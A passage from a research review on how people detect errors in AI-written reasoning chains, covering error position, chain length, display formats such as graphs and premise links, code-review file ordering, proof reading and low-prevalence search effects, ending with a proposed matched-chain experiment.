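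This is causal dependence, which concerns what the model would have written if a sentence had been missing. Inherited errors spread through logical dependence, where a later claim follows only if certain earlier claims are true. In Version A, the income of $370 is wrong because it uses the false total of 74, whatever the model would have written without step 1. So a person could be excellent at tracing errors through a calculation and still do badly on this test.

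The results also suggest that participants were not simply guessing. They scored 37.8% for one model, DeepSeek-R1, but only 20.9% for the other, Qwen3-32B, which is significantly below chance by a rough calculation from the published spread of scores. To score below chance, they must have preferred certain wrong options. They may have tended to choose logically relevant sentences over remarks such as "Okay, let's see", although the experiment did not test this.

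Participants also sped up during the session, from about 81 seconds per question to about 43, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Levy and colleagues conclude that fatigue did not affect performance, but the evidence is weak because participants scored 29%, which could not have fallen much further before reaching the 25% expected from guessing. They also sped up over an hour of separate questions, not from the first step of a chain to the last. The result does show that people can read faster without becoming less accurate, perhaps because they have become familiar with the task.

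### How people read proofs

Proofs resemble reasoning chains more closely, because a reader has to judge whether each line follows from earlier ones. Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four short attempts at a proof about divisibility by 3, and without help the students judged them no better than chance. Weber (2008) asked eight mathematicians to judge the same four, and all eight agreed on only two. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, by Inglis and Alcock, summarizes both studies and reports a third, which tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they read these four proofs and two more.

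Three of the six proofs contained clear mistakes. The table compares them with Proof 2, which Selden and Selden regarded as a genuine proof.

| Proof | Where it first goes wrong | Mathematicians who rejected it | Undergraduates who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof 1 | Line 2 of 7 | 12 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Proof 4 | Line 2 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Proof 6 | Line 5 of 9 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 18 |
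| Proof 2 | No clear mistake | 5 of 12 | 7 of 18 |

The undergraduates rejected Proof 6 slightly more often than the two proofs with earlier mistakes, but this is almost no evidence that position matters, because the mistakes are of different kinds and a difference of one to three students could easily be due to chance. The students also rejected Proof 2 as often as Proof 4, so some of their correct rejections may have been lucky. The mathematicians rejected every clearly flawed proof, so their rejection rate for these proofs did not vary with the position of the error.

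The error in Proof 6 leaves no clues in later lines. The proof is meant to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Line 5 states that every number with this remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. Inglis and Alcock describe the rest of the argument as logically sound. The theorem is also true, so a reader who compares the conclusion with what they already know will find nothing wrong.

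All the theorems in the study were true. This makes *q* close to zero in the formula above, so inherited errors do little or nothing to help people find early mistakes. The same applies to AI solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Inherited errors are more useful as clues in calculations with wrong answers, where they may produce a negative length or a profit larger than the income.

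In the eye-tracking data, the mathematicians first looked at the last line after 50% of their total reading time, on average, and the undergraduates after 66%. For proofs of this length, reading straight through once at an even pace would have taken them there after about 80% to 90% of that time. Both groups therefore had time left to reread, but neither went straight to the conclusion. Some mathematicians in Weber's study had said they skim a proof for its structure before reading it closely. Inglis and Alcock argue that skimming would have taken readers to the last line well before the halfway point.

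This matters for the idea that late errors are easier to find because they are near the answer. Readers did not look at the last line early, while they were fresh, so any extra scrutiny it got must have come after they had seen most of the argument. A reasoning chain with its answer in bold or in a box may be different, since a reader might look there first. None of these proofs had a numerical answer to pick out.

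Readers moved mostly between neighbouring lines. Mathematicians moved between lines about 79 times per proof and undergraduates about 53 times, and most of the difference came from moves between consecutive lines. In Proof 6, mathematicians were especially likely to go back and forth where a line needed an unstated justification, which suggests that they were checking whether that line followed from the previous one.

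Looking back and forth between adjacent steps is a good way to check whether step 5 follows from step 4, but not whether step 9 uses a false result from step 2. If people also read reasoning chains this way, they may notice an inherited error and blame the step where it appears, or an adjacent one, without going back to its source. This is only an inference, because eye movements do not show what a reader concludes, and a reader may remember an earlier line without looking at it again.

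The proofs were short, and everyone knew they had to decide whether each one was valid, whereas people who read AI reasoning often just want to understand the answer. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) later found negligible differences between the eye movements of people told to check proofs and people told to understand them. This makes it more reasonable to apply the findings about reading order to ordinary readers, but they may still catch fewer errors, since people can look at the same lines for the same time with different questions in mind.

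### File position in code review

The strongest evidence that an error's position affects whether people find it comes from code review, in which programmers read one another's changes before adding them to a project. Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, so a file's name can determine whether a reviewer sees it first or last. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 developers to review a change to five short files. They put one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. They did not tell participants beforehand that the code contained defects.

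In one defect, a program's documentation listed a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. In the other, a missing "break" instruction caused the program to apply the wrong shipping cost to orders from the UK.

| Defect | Found in the first file | Found in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
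| Both combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The effect was statistically significant for the discount defect (*p* = 0.011) but not for the missing break (*p* = 0.346). In the combined data, 34 of the 50 developers who found exactly one defect found the one in the first file, and 16 found the one in the last. A split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time if defects were equally easy to find in both positions.

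Fregnan and colleagues counted a defect as found only if the developer left a comment near it that clearly described it, so the experiment measured localization. They also made sure the two flawed files were unconnected and minimized links between other non-adjacent files. This helps isolate the effect of attention, but it removes most of the help that errors inherited by later steps might give people in finding an early mistake in a reasoning chain.

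The researchers suggest that the two defects differed because they took different amounts of effort to find. To find the missing discount level, a developer had to understand the documentation and compare it with the code. An experienced programmer could recognize the missing break as a familiar pattern, and one participant said they routinely looked for it. If this explanation is right, position should matter more for a subtle logical error than for a familiar arithmetic slip. Two defects are too few to test this, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

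On average, the first file was visible on the screen for 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. If detection is 57% after 8.58 minutes, the search model from earlier predicts about 45% after 6.09 minutes, compared with the 40% that Fregnan and colleagues observed. By this rough estimate, shorter viewing would account for about 12 of the 17 points. But developers may not have been reading a file the whole time it was visible, and they may have spent some of the extra time on the first file working out what the change was for. The times also don't show whether developers moved on because they were tired, trusted the author or wanted to finish.

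Most participants were unaware of the effect. When the researchers revealed the defects and asked whether position had affected their ability to find them, 72.6% said no for the discount defect and 76.4% said no for the missing break. Asking people whether they checked the end of a chain carefully is therefore probably a poor substitute for measuring how carefully they checked.

An effect measured across files is hard to convert into an effect across steps. Detection fell by about 30% in relative terms after four earlier files. If detection depends on the number of separate items, this is a fall of about 9% per item, and the five sound steps before the error in Version B would reduce direct detection from 60% to 38%. If it depends on the amount of text, the fall is only about 0.2% per line, since each file had 44 to 63 lines, and five short steps would leave detection at about 59%. The experiment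 compared only the first and last of five files, so its results do not establish which estimate is closer. The experiment is more directly relevant to traces with hundreds of lines than to a six-step solution.

### Position in real code reviews

Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests (sets of proposed changes) from open-source projects. Files that appeared later received fewer review comments, even after the researchers accounted for the size of each change, the number of commenters and whether the file contained tests. A reanalysis of their data in Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) found that comments fell by around 16% with each file. At that rate, the fifth file would receive about half as many comments as the first.

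Alphabetical order might still put different kinds of files first. To address this, *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) compared alphabetical with random order in reviews of a large software project. Random order better separates the effect of position from differences between files. But the study counted comments, which may ask questions or suggest style changes, so it cannot show how many defects reviewers missed.

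Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the consequences of missed defects in 330,343 pull requests with at least two files. They labelled a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. The overall association between position and hidden bugs was very weak (*d* = 0.044).

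This difference is much smaller than the one in the experiment, but the measure is also much cruder. Rahman and colleagues identified bug fixes from words such as "fix" and "error" in the descriptions of changes, and a later fix does not prove that the original reviewer missed anything. The comparison also mixes position with length, because only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file. The share of files with hidden bugs varied far more with the number of files than with position, from over 60% in pull requests with two or three files to 35.1% in those with ten. Rahman and colleagues present their results as associations, not as evidence that position causes missed bugs.

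Code reviewers can choose where to start, and different reviewers may inspect different files. Readers of a reasoning chain usually have to follow the steps in sequence to understand them. The order of steps may therefore affect what readers see first more than the order of files does, but readers also have more reason to return to an early step when a later one uses it.

### Errors in research papers

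Peer review could provide another test. Researchers could insert errors into the opening and closing pages of a manuscript and compare how often reviewers find them. But different parts of a paper tend to contain different kinds of error. A reviewer may need training to notice an unsuitable statistical test in the methods section, while an exaggerated claim in the conclusion may be obvious to anyone who has read the results.

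Reviewers also may not read in page order. One might start with the abstract, go to the figures and read the methods last. Important numbers often appear in several places, so an altered percentage in the results could be easier to notice because it contradicts the abstract. To measure the effect of position, researchers would need to put the same type of error in different places for different reviewers, keep the number of contradictions equal and record each reviewer's reading order. The results would apply better to long AI reports with separate sections than to a chain in which each step uses the one before.

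## How the display of steps changes what readers catch

The arrangement of material can affect what people catch. In the code review experiment, the same defect in the same code was harder to find when its file came last in the list. Dividing or drawing the same reasoning differently should help if readers miss flawed steps mainly because a chain is hard work to read, but it should make little difference if they don't know enough to recognize the flaw.

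### One solution in four formats

Zhou and colleagues tested this with 125 undergraduates at two US universities. Each student checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems, all in one randomly assigned format. An AI model tagged the facts, steps and calculations in each solution, and a model then built a page in each format from those tags. The four versions were meant to contain the same reasoning and inserted error.

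The plain-text version presented the steps as paragraphs. The other three versions were interactive. One showed the text one step at a time, with buttons to move forward and back. Another wrote each step as a line of pseudocode (informal program code), and the last drew the quantities as boxes, with lines between them for the operations. All three interactive versions also kept the problem and a summary of its numbers in a panel on the left and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

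| Format | Right verdict | Right step named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Each interactive-format group did significantly better than the plain-text group on both measures. The graph had the largest effect. A randomly chosen student from the graph group would have a better verdict score than a randomly chosen student from the plain-text group about three times out of four.

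Greater suspicion could explain the higher verdict scores, since nine of the ten solutions were flawed, but it is hard to explain the localization result that way. If the graph's extra 12 points in right verdicts had come entirely from suspicious students who then guessed which of the five or six steps was wrong, localization would have risen by about 2 points instead of the observed 19.

The graph users were also no slower, so extra time does not explain their better results. In the search model, plain-text readers would have needed nearly twice as long to match the graph users' localization rate. This fits the idea that reading load causes some misses, at least when readers already understand the content of the solution. The students had all taken mathematics beyond high school, and the problems were for schoolchildren.

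However, the interactive formats changed several things at once. A panel that keeps the problem's numbers in view makes it easier to notice when a step miscopies one, regardless of how the steps are laid out. Colour could help in the same way. To test whether dividing the text helps on its own, researchers would need a plain-text version with the same panel and colours.

The published statistics also contain mistakes. The paper gives the same test result, *H*(3) = 13.12 with *p* = 0.004, for verdicts, localization and response time. Three different outcomes would almost never produce identical values, so at least two are probably copying errors. The result for time looks especially doubtful, because the averages differ by less than 7 seconds and the standard deviations are around 40. One follow-up test on localization has *U* = 300.8, which is impossible because *U* must be a multiple of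 0.5. The percentages may still be right, and the gap between plain text and the graph is large, but someone should recompute the tests from the raw data before relying on the exact significance levels.

### Length and position in the same experiment

All the solutions had four to seven steps. Zhou and colleagues chose this range because they thought errors in shorter problems might be trivial to find and longer problems might overburden participants. They also limited each student to ten solutions because they expected attention to decline. These precautions were sensible, but the experiment assumed that length has an effect and cannot show whether a graph helps more with a long chain than with a short one.

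The paper does not break results down by the position of the error. An analyst with the raw responses could do so, since the software recorded which step each student named and the researchers knew which step was wrong. This would show whether the plain-text group's extra misses were mainly early or late errors. If they were mainly near the end, this would suggest that the interactive formats help readers stay attentive. If they were mainly errors whose effects appear several steps later, the drawn links would better explain the difference between the groups.

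An appendix gives results for each of the nine types of error, which include wrong calculations, missing steps and confused units. The formats did not differ significantly for any single type. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit is general, but there are too few judgments to show whether it is. Each student saw each type once, so there are only about 31 judgments of each type per format. With so few, a true difference as large as the overall one between plain text and the graph would usually not be significant.

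### Formats that add planning

Lim and colleagues compared six formats with 50 participants, and plain steps gave the best results. GPT-5 wrote the chains, which averaged three or four steps depending on the type of problem. In the plan-and-solve format, the model states a plan and then carries it out. In least-to-most, it splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. In buffer of thoughts, it fits the problem to a template drawn from earlier problems. Self-consistency shows several chains and how much their answers agree. In the sixth format, the model gives a direct answer.

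The table gives counts because the percentages come from so few judgments. In their detailed results, Lim and colleagues treat "I cannot determine" as a report of an error, whether the chain is flawed or sound.

| Format | Flawed chains: error reported | Flawed chains: right step named | Sound chains: error reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 |
| Plan-and-solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 |
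| Least-to-most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 |
| Buffer of thoughts | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 |

People detected between 92% and 96% of errors in every format, but their ability to say where the error was varied. The published localization rates are 95.5% for plain steps and 57.1% for plan-and-solve. These rates cover only the people who named a step; over all the flawed chains, they are 88% and 50%. A gap this wide between two given formats would arise by chance about 1% of the time, but six formats make fifteen pairs, so the chance of finding at least one such gap is higher.

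The number of chains is a bigger problem than the number of people. Lim and colleagues made only six flawed chains in the plan-and-solve format, so an average of four people judged each one. Two or three errors in ambiguous places could account for most of the failures. These errors may have been unusual. After naming a step, participants said what kind of error it contained, and none of the 12 who found the right step in a plan-and-solve chain chose the type the researchers had recorded. For plain steps, 10 of 21 did.

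A plan may also make it unclear which step contains the error. If the shop solution began with a plan to tax the income and later calculated 25% of $360, a reader could reasonably mark either the plan or the calculation as wrong. Only one choice would match the researchers' label, even if the reader understood the mistake.

The false-alarm rates of 7.7% for plain steps and 19.2% for plan-and-solve are much weaker evidence. They differ by three judgments, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. Balanced accuracy was 92% for plain steps and 88% for plan-and-solve, so readers told sound chains from flawed ones about equally well in both formats.

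Participants' preferences were a poor guide to their performance. When asked which format was most helpful overall, 13 of the 50 chose plan-and-solve and 11 chose plain steps. Least-to-most got the most votes for making errors easy to locate, 13 against 10 for plain steps, but participants located more errors in plain steps. A developer who chose a display by asking users which they liked could pick one that makes checking harder.

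### Comparing the two experiments

One experiment found that plain text was the worst format and the other that it was the best, but they compared different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed and changed how it looked. Lim and colleagues had the model write a new solution for each format, so the wording, detail and length changed too. Lim's formats did not include a graph, and Zhou's did not add a plan. Both results would make sense if it helps readers to see how the existing steps connect but hinders them to have another layer of text to check.

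Plain text also had less room for improvement in Lim's study. The chains were shorter, and the web page broke all of them into numbered steps, so the plain format was already well organized. With plain text, people named the right step in 88% of flawed chains in Lim's study, against 66% in Zhou's. The problems, errors and procedures also differed between the studies, so the shorter chains may not explain this difference.

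Nearly half of the plain chains in Lim's study were flawed, compared with 90% of the solutions in Zhou's. A reader who expected errors could have raised several false alarms in Lim's study but at most one in Zhou's.

Repetition may matter most, because each of Lim's participants judged a single problem in all six formats, with some versions sound and others flawed. By the third version, an attentive person would know what the answer ought to be and could spot an error by comparing versions, without following the argument. The researchers randomized the order, so repetition should not have favored any one format. But it probably made errors easier to detect in every format, which may be why the rates were all above 90%. It also removes much of the reading effort that a better display is supposed to reduce. A study measuring that effort should show each person each problem only once, as Zhou's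 did.

### Linking each step to its premises

A graph may help because it shows readers which earlier steps they need. In the sound version of the shop chain, step 6 subtracts the tax from the profit, so it depends directly on steps 4 and 5. A reader who trusts those two can check step 6 without returning to steps 1, 2 and 3. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, and have an AI model list the premises of every step in a chain.

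An AI checker then looks for calculation mistakes in each step alone, and for faulty logic using only the step and its premises. Finally, a program follows the links to find steps that are valid in themselves but rest on a wrong premise. Mukherjee and colleagues call these inherited errors "accumulation errors". The collection contained 741 of them, nearly as many as the 764 steps with an error of their own.

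Showing the links could save readers more comparisons as chains get longer. The chains averaged 7.3 steps and 10.4 links, or about 1.4 links per step. A reader who compared every step with every earlier one would make about 23 comparisons. If the number of links per step stayed the same, a reader of a 30-step chain would have about 43 links to check instead of 435 pairs. Few people would compare every pair, but a reader of plain text has to work out which pairs matter.

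The links save less effort when a reader wants to trace an answer back to its origin. These chains averaged 7.3 steps, and the longest line of dependent steps averaged six. School mathematics is mostly sequential, so a reader who followed only the links would still have to read most of the chain. The links would save more effort in an argument with several independent branches.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on AI checkers, not people. Most models labeled steps more accurately when given only the premises, by 6 to 16 percentage points according to the paper's summary. One small model's accuracy on competition problems fell from 60.2% to 54.9%. The gains were largest for inherited errors. In flawed solutions to school problems, Llama 3.1 70B, one of the larger models, identified 12% of inherited errors when given the whole chain and 57.5% when using its own premise links.

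The same model's accuracy on correct steps fell from 96.8% to 88.8%, so part of the improvement came from flagging more steps as wrong, including correct ones. On competition problems with error-free solutions, its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%. All the checkers date from 2024, and newer ones may have less trouble with a full chain. People may also respond differently, because they can ignore an irrelevant step more easily than these models could but have more trouble remembering a relevant one from two pages earlier.

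Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a missing premise can make a step impossible to verify, while an unnecessary one does little harm. The larger models found over 90% of premises in most tests. If the link between the rent and the profit were missing from the shop chain, a reader would see 360 − 240 without being shown where the 240 came from. A careful reader would look for its source, but someone in a hurry might assume the display had shown everything relevant.

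### ReasonDiag and long traces

Chen and colleagues surveyed nine users about their difficulties with long traces and built ReasonDiag to reduce how much people have to read. ReasonDiag splits a trace into sentences, sets aside those that make no checkable claim, and finds the premises of the rest using the same approach as Mukherjee and colleagues. It then searches the web for evidence on factual claims and translates the logic into formulas that a solver program can test.

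The reader sees the result in three linked views. One shows all the steps along a line, with red arcs from each suspected error to the later steps that depend on it. Another groups the steps into sections with short summaries and shows the links between them. The third shows the original text. Clicking a suspected error shows its premises or the evidence for and against it.

A mathematics student used ReasonDiag to check a 97-step calculation. She started from the final answer, which was outlined in red because it depended on an error, and followed the links back to the step where the error began. In a subtraction, the model had borrowed from the thousands digit but had not reduced that digit by one.

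The display could reduce reading considerably. In 13 traces that Chen and colleagues had people label by hand, 1,171 of 2,030 sentences made a checkable claim. On average across traces, ReasonDiag flagged 80.1% of the wrong sentences, but only 30.6% of its flags were correct. At those rates, a trace with ten wrong sentences would have about 26 flags, eight of them right. A reader who checked only the flagged sentences would check 26 instead of 90, the average number of checkable sentences per trace, but would miss the other two errors.

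Nobody has yet shown that people find more errors with ReasonDiag than without it. Sixteen people tried it on two traces in 50-minute sessions and rated it highly, with an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. The study had no comparison group reading plain text, and the published results do not include the number of errors participants found. People in Lim's study tended to favour formats other than the ones that helped them most, so high ratings are not good evidence of better checking.

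Drawing the links can also make long chains hard to read. When one step affects many others, the lines crowd together, and one participant said it became impossible to tell which steps they connected. The clarity of the red arcs got the lowest average rating, 5.44. Chen and colleagues suggest merging simple operations into larger steps, which would reduce the number of lines but make it harder to pinpoint an error.

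Many users never see a full trace. According to Chen and colleagues, as of March 2026 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed chatbot users only summaries of the reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the reasoning itself. ReasonDiag can analyse a summary with enough steps, but not the steps the summary omits.

### When one wrong flag spreads

The links between steps that help readers trace a real error can also spread a false flag. If ReasonDiag wrongly flags an early step, it may also flag the steps that depend on it. Chen and colleagues found that this spreading produced 44.48% of the false flags. By a rough calculation that pools all the traces, removing those flags would raise the share of correct flags from 31% to about 44%. GPT-5 achieved a similar 43.2% when the researchers simply asked it to judge each sentence, but it found fewer of the errors (65.8%) than ReasonDiag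 did.

The damage was worst in two traces where ReasonDiag misjudged a central statement near the beginning. It flagged every real error in both, but only 8% of its flags in one trace and 5% in the other were correct. The published figures imply that the second trace had about seven wrong sentences and that ReasonDiag flagged more than 120 of the 154 it checked, so the flags would give a reader little help in finding the errors.

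The position of a false flag therefore matters for the same reason as the position of a real error. In the sound version of the shop chain, a false flag on step 1 could spread to steps 2, 4, 5 and 6, leaving only the rent calculation unflagged. A false flag on step 6 would affect no other step. The early flag would make the chain look far worse, although the tool would have made one mistake in either case.

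Chen and colleagues argue that readers can follow a cluster of flags back to its source and check that step. In the shop chain, someone who confirms that 12 × 6 is 72 can dismiss all five flags at once. This works only if the reader can judge the source, which is easy for a multiplication but much harder for the central claim of a long proof. A reader who wrongly accepts the first flag would reject a sound chain. In a chain with a real error near the end, the same reader might blame an earlier step and never check the faulty one.

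## Separating length and position from other causes

Long solutions usually come from hard problems, and more steps usually depend on an early error than on a late one. A difference in detection between long and short chains, or between early and late errors, may therefore have a cause other than length or position. Plausible causes are problem difficulty, the type of error, the number of steps that depend on it, whether the final answer is wrong, reading time, the reader's expertise, and how many of the chains contain errors.

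### Difficulty and remaining steps

Length can look more harmful than it is when the longer chains come from harder problems. Researchers can prevent this by showing the same problem at every length. Choosing problems by how well a model solves them creates a different bias. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 solved in all six formats. This made the formats comparable, but the remaining problems were probably easier than those people meet in practice.

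Position is harder to isolate. An experiment on AI models, not human readers, shows how an average can mislead. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains in which a small model had reached the right answer and altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer, which Jia and Mu call error propagation. The last row is calculated from the position and the number of steps left.

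| | Early (25%) | Middle (50%) | Late (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chains | 33.5% | 27.4% | 22.5% |
| Chains with 3 or 4 steps left | 29.4% | 23.1% | 30.6% |
| Total steps in those chains | about 4–5 | about 6–8 | about 12–16 |

Over all chains, propagation falls steadily as the alteration comes later. But an early alteration also leaves more steps in which the model can use the false result, and propagation rises from 19.7% with one or two steps left to 41.0% with nine or more. Among alterations with three or four steps left, late ones propagate most and middle ones least.

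Jia and Mu attribute most of this change to difficulty. Among late alterations with three or four steps left, 38.1% propagated on the hardest collection of problems and 4.8% on school mathematics, so the average depends heavily on the mix of problems. An alteration three quarters of the way through with three steps left implies a chain of about 12 steps, although Jia and Mu describe these chains as short. Holding the remaining steps fixed therefore let the total length vary about threefold. Jia and Mu acknowledge that they had too little data to control for everything at once.

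These percentages don't measure how often people notice a false step, but they show that the order of human detection rates by position could reverse after accounting for dependent steps or difficulty. Even for models, the direction of the position effect is unsettled. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), which also placed single errors at chosen positions, stresses "late-stage fragility".

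### The error and the steps after it

Different types of error may occur in different parts of a chain. For example, a model might misread the problem in its first few steps and make arithmetic slips later. Readers in Park and colleagues' experiment caught contradictions far more often than omissions, so a difference between error types could easily look like an effect of position. Experimenters can avoid this by testing the same flawed sentence at every position.

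An early mistake can look easier to spot than it is because later steps inherit the error. The number of steps that depend on the error should therefore be the same at every position.

Those steps must also use the false result. If a researcher changes only step 1 of the shop problem, to 12 × 6 = 74, step 2 will still say 72 × 5 = 360. Readers can then catch the early error by noticing the contradiction, but an error in the last step has no later step to contradict it. Having a model write the remaining steps may not help. On school mathematics, the main model in Jia and Mu's experiment reached a wrong answer after only 3.9% of alterations, and it usually continued as if the step had not been altered. The researcher has to recalculate the dependent steps instead.

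A wrong answer can also prompt readers to look for a mistake. If models often repair or abandon their early errors, a larger share of late errors will leave the answer wrong, and late errors will look easier to detect. If early errors usually spoil the answer more often than late ones, early errors will look easier to detect instead. In a controlled experiment, every flawed chain should end with a wrong answer that is off by the same amount.

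### Inserted and natural errors

Only inserted errors allow this much control. Lim and colleagues used them because a model's own errors were hard to control across formats, and they warn that the results may depend on the type and location of the error.

Errors inserted by hand can be unusually hard to find. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* (2005) compared real software faults with faults that people had planted by hand and with "mutants", which a program makes by applying simple rules. The mutants were similar to real faults, but the hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect. The study used suites of software tests to detect the faults, so the result may not hold for human readers.

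People who write errors for research often try to make them subtle. Recchia and colleagues told their science experts that a flawed solution should be able to fool non-experts who had time to search the internet. For their programming collection, they kept planted bugs that GPT-4 had failed to identify. Readers would probably catch ordinary errors more often than these.

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) found that bugs in model-written code generally differed from human ones and that faulty code could look correct at first glance. Programmers surveyed for the study said most of the bugs were easy to diagnose, but misread requirements and missed special cases were harder. A test with only arithmetic slips would leave out mistakes like these.

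*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) shows that training models on errors inserted into tasks such as multiplication and Sudoku failed to make them correct their own errors. People might likewise learn to spot inserted errors without getting better at finding natural ones.

One compromise is to imitate natural errors. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* changed a number by a small amount or swapped an arithmetic operator, to simulate mistakes the researchers had seen in the model's output. Another is to collect flawed sentences that models wrote, have experts confirm the errors, and insert each sentence into matched chains. This would still leave out natural errors that the experts missed. With either method, the errors should be moderately hard to find, because if readers catch almost all or almost none of them, the results cannot show an effect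 of length or position.

### Reading time and expertise

In the search model, a fixed total time per chain is enough to make detection fall with length. If readers get a fixed number of seconds per step, any effect of length must come from something other than reduced time per step, such as memory or tiredness. Self-paced reading is closer to ordinary use, but readers may spend extra time on long chains and hide an effect that would appear when they are busy, so researchers need to log the time spent on each step.

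Extra time cannot make up for missing knowledge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors spent a median of 50 minutes per task reviewing code, but AI critics caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. The contractors had substantial Python experience but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge a task required. If long chains cover more topics than short ones, their readers will more often reach a step they cannot judge, and length will seem more harmful than it is.

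Differences between readers can also hide an effect. Of the 64 people who began the study by Lim and colleagues, 51 finished. If an experiment assigned each person a single length, and less skilled readers were more likely to give up on long chains, those who finished the long chains would be unusually skilled. Having everyone read chains of every length largely prevents this. After the main task, researchers could also show each reader the flawed steps on their own. A reader who still sees nothing wrong probably lacks the knowledge to recognize the error, while one who now spots it must have overlooked it in the chain.

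### When errors are rare

Half of the chains in an experiment may be flawed, but the share may be much lower in everyday use. Visual search researchers have found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

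*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect of rarity in a hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammography cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the session, although knowing that the session was a test may have made them more careful.

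Rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell whether a target was present did not reliably change (a difference of 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and it did not differ significantly between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.8 may be an overestimate.

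*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. Finding a false inference is also very different from finding a shape, so the size of the effect of rarity in visual search is a poor guide to its size in reasoning chains.

The rarity of errors could change the effects of length and position. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes evidence that people stop searching sooner and inspect less of the display when targets are rare. Someone who read a chain in order and stopped early would mainly miss late errors. An experiment in which many chains contain errors could therefore find little effect of position even if the effect is large in ordinary use, where errors may be rarer.

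Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people each completed 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they said whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. The researchers could not control when people's minds wandered, so this is weaker evidence about the cause than a controlled comparison would be.

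If readers' minds wander during a long run of sound steps, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of rarity. When a flawed chain contains one independent error, that error is 1 of 8 steps in a short chain but 1 of 32 in a longer one. This difference remains even if half of the chains at every length are flawed. Adding errors to the long chains would remove it, but would also give readers more chances to reject those chains. Part of any length effect may therefore be a prevalence effect, caused by errors being rarer among the steps of a longer chain.

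The share of flawed chains should still be the same at every length. If long chains are flawed more often, readers may learn to distrust them, and detection will rise with length even if readers are no better at finding the errors. A practice session full of errors could also make readers miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

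### An experiment with matched chains

A direct test could use three lengths and three relative positions. Suppose each problem asks for the total cost of an order. Step 1 gives the number of kinds of goods in the order. Each kind then takes two steps, one for the quantity and one for the cost, and the last step adds up the costs. One quantity step wrongly gives 14 crates of 12 bottles as 158 bottles instead of 168. At $2 a bottle, the next step gives a cost of $316, so the final total is $20 too low.

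This pair does not depend on any other, so researchers can move it without changing a word. An order with 3 kinds of goods takes 8 steps, one with 7 takes 16, and one with 15 takes 32. The flawed step would appear in these places:

| Chain length | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 |
| 16 steps | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 12 |
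| 32 steps | Step 8 | Step 16 | Step 24 |

In all nine versions, the only steps that depend on the error are the cost of the bottles and the final total. The error is at step 4 in chains of two different lengths, and at step 8 in chains of two different lengths, so researchers can also compare lengths while keeping the error at the same step number.

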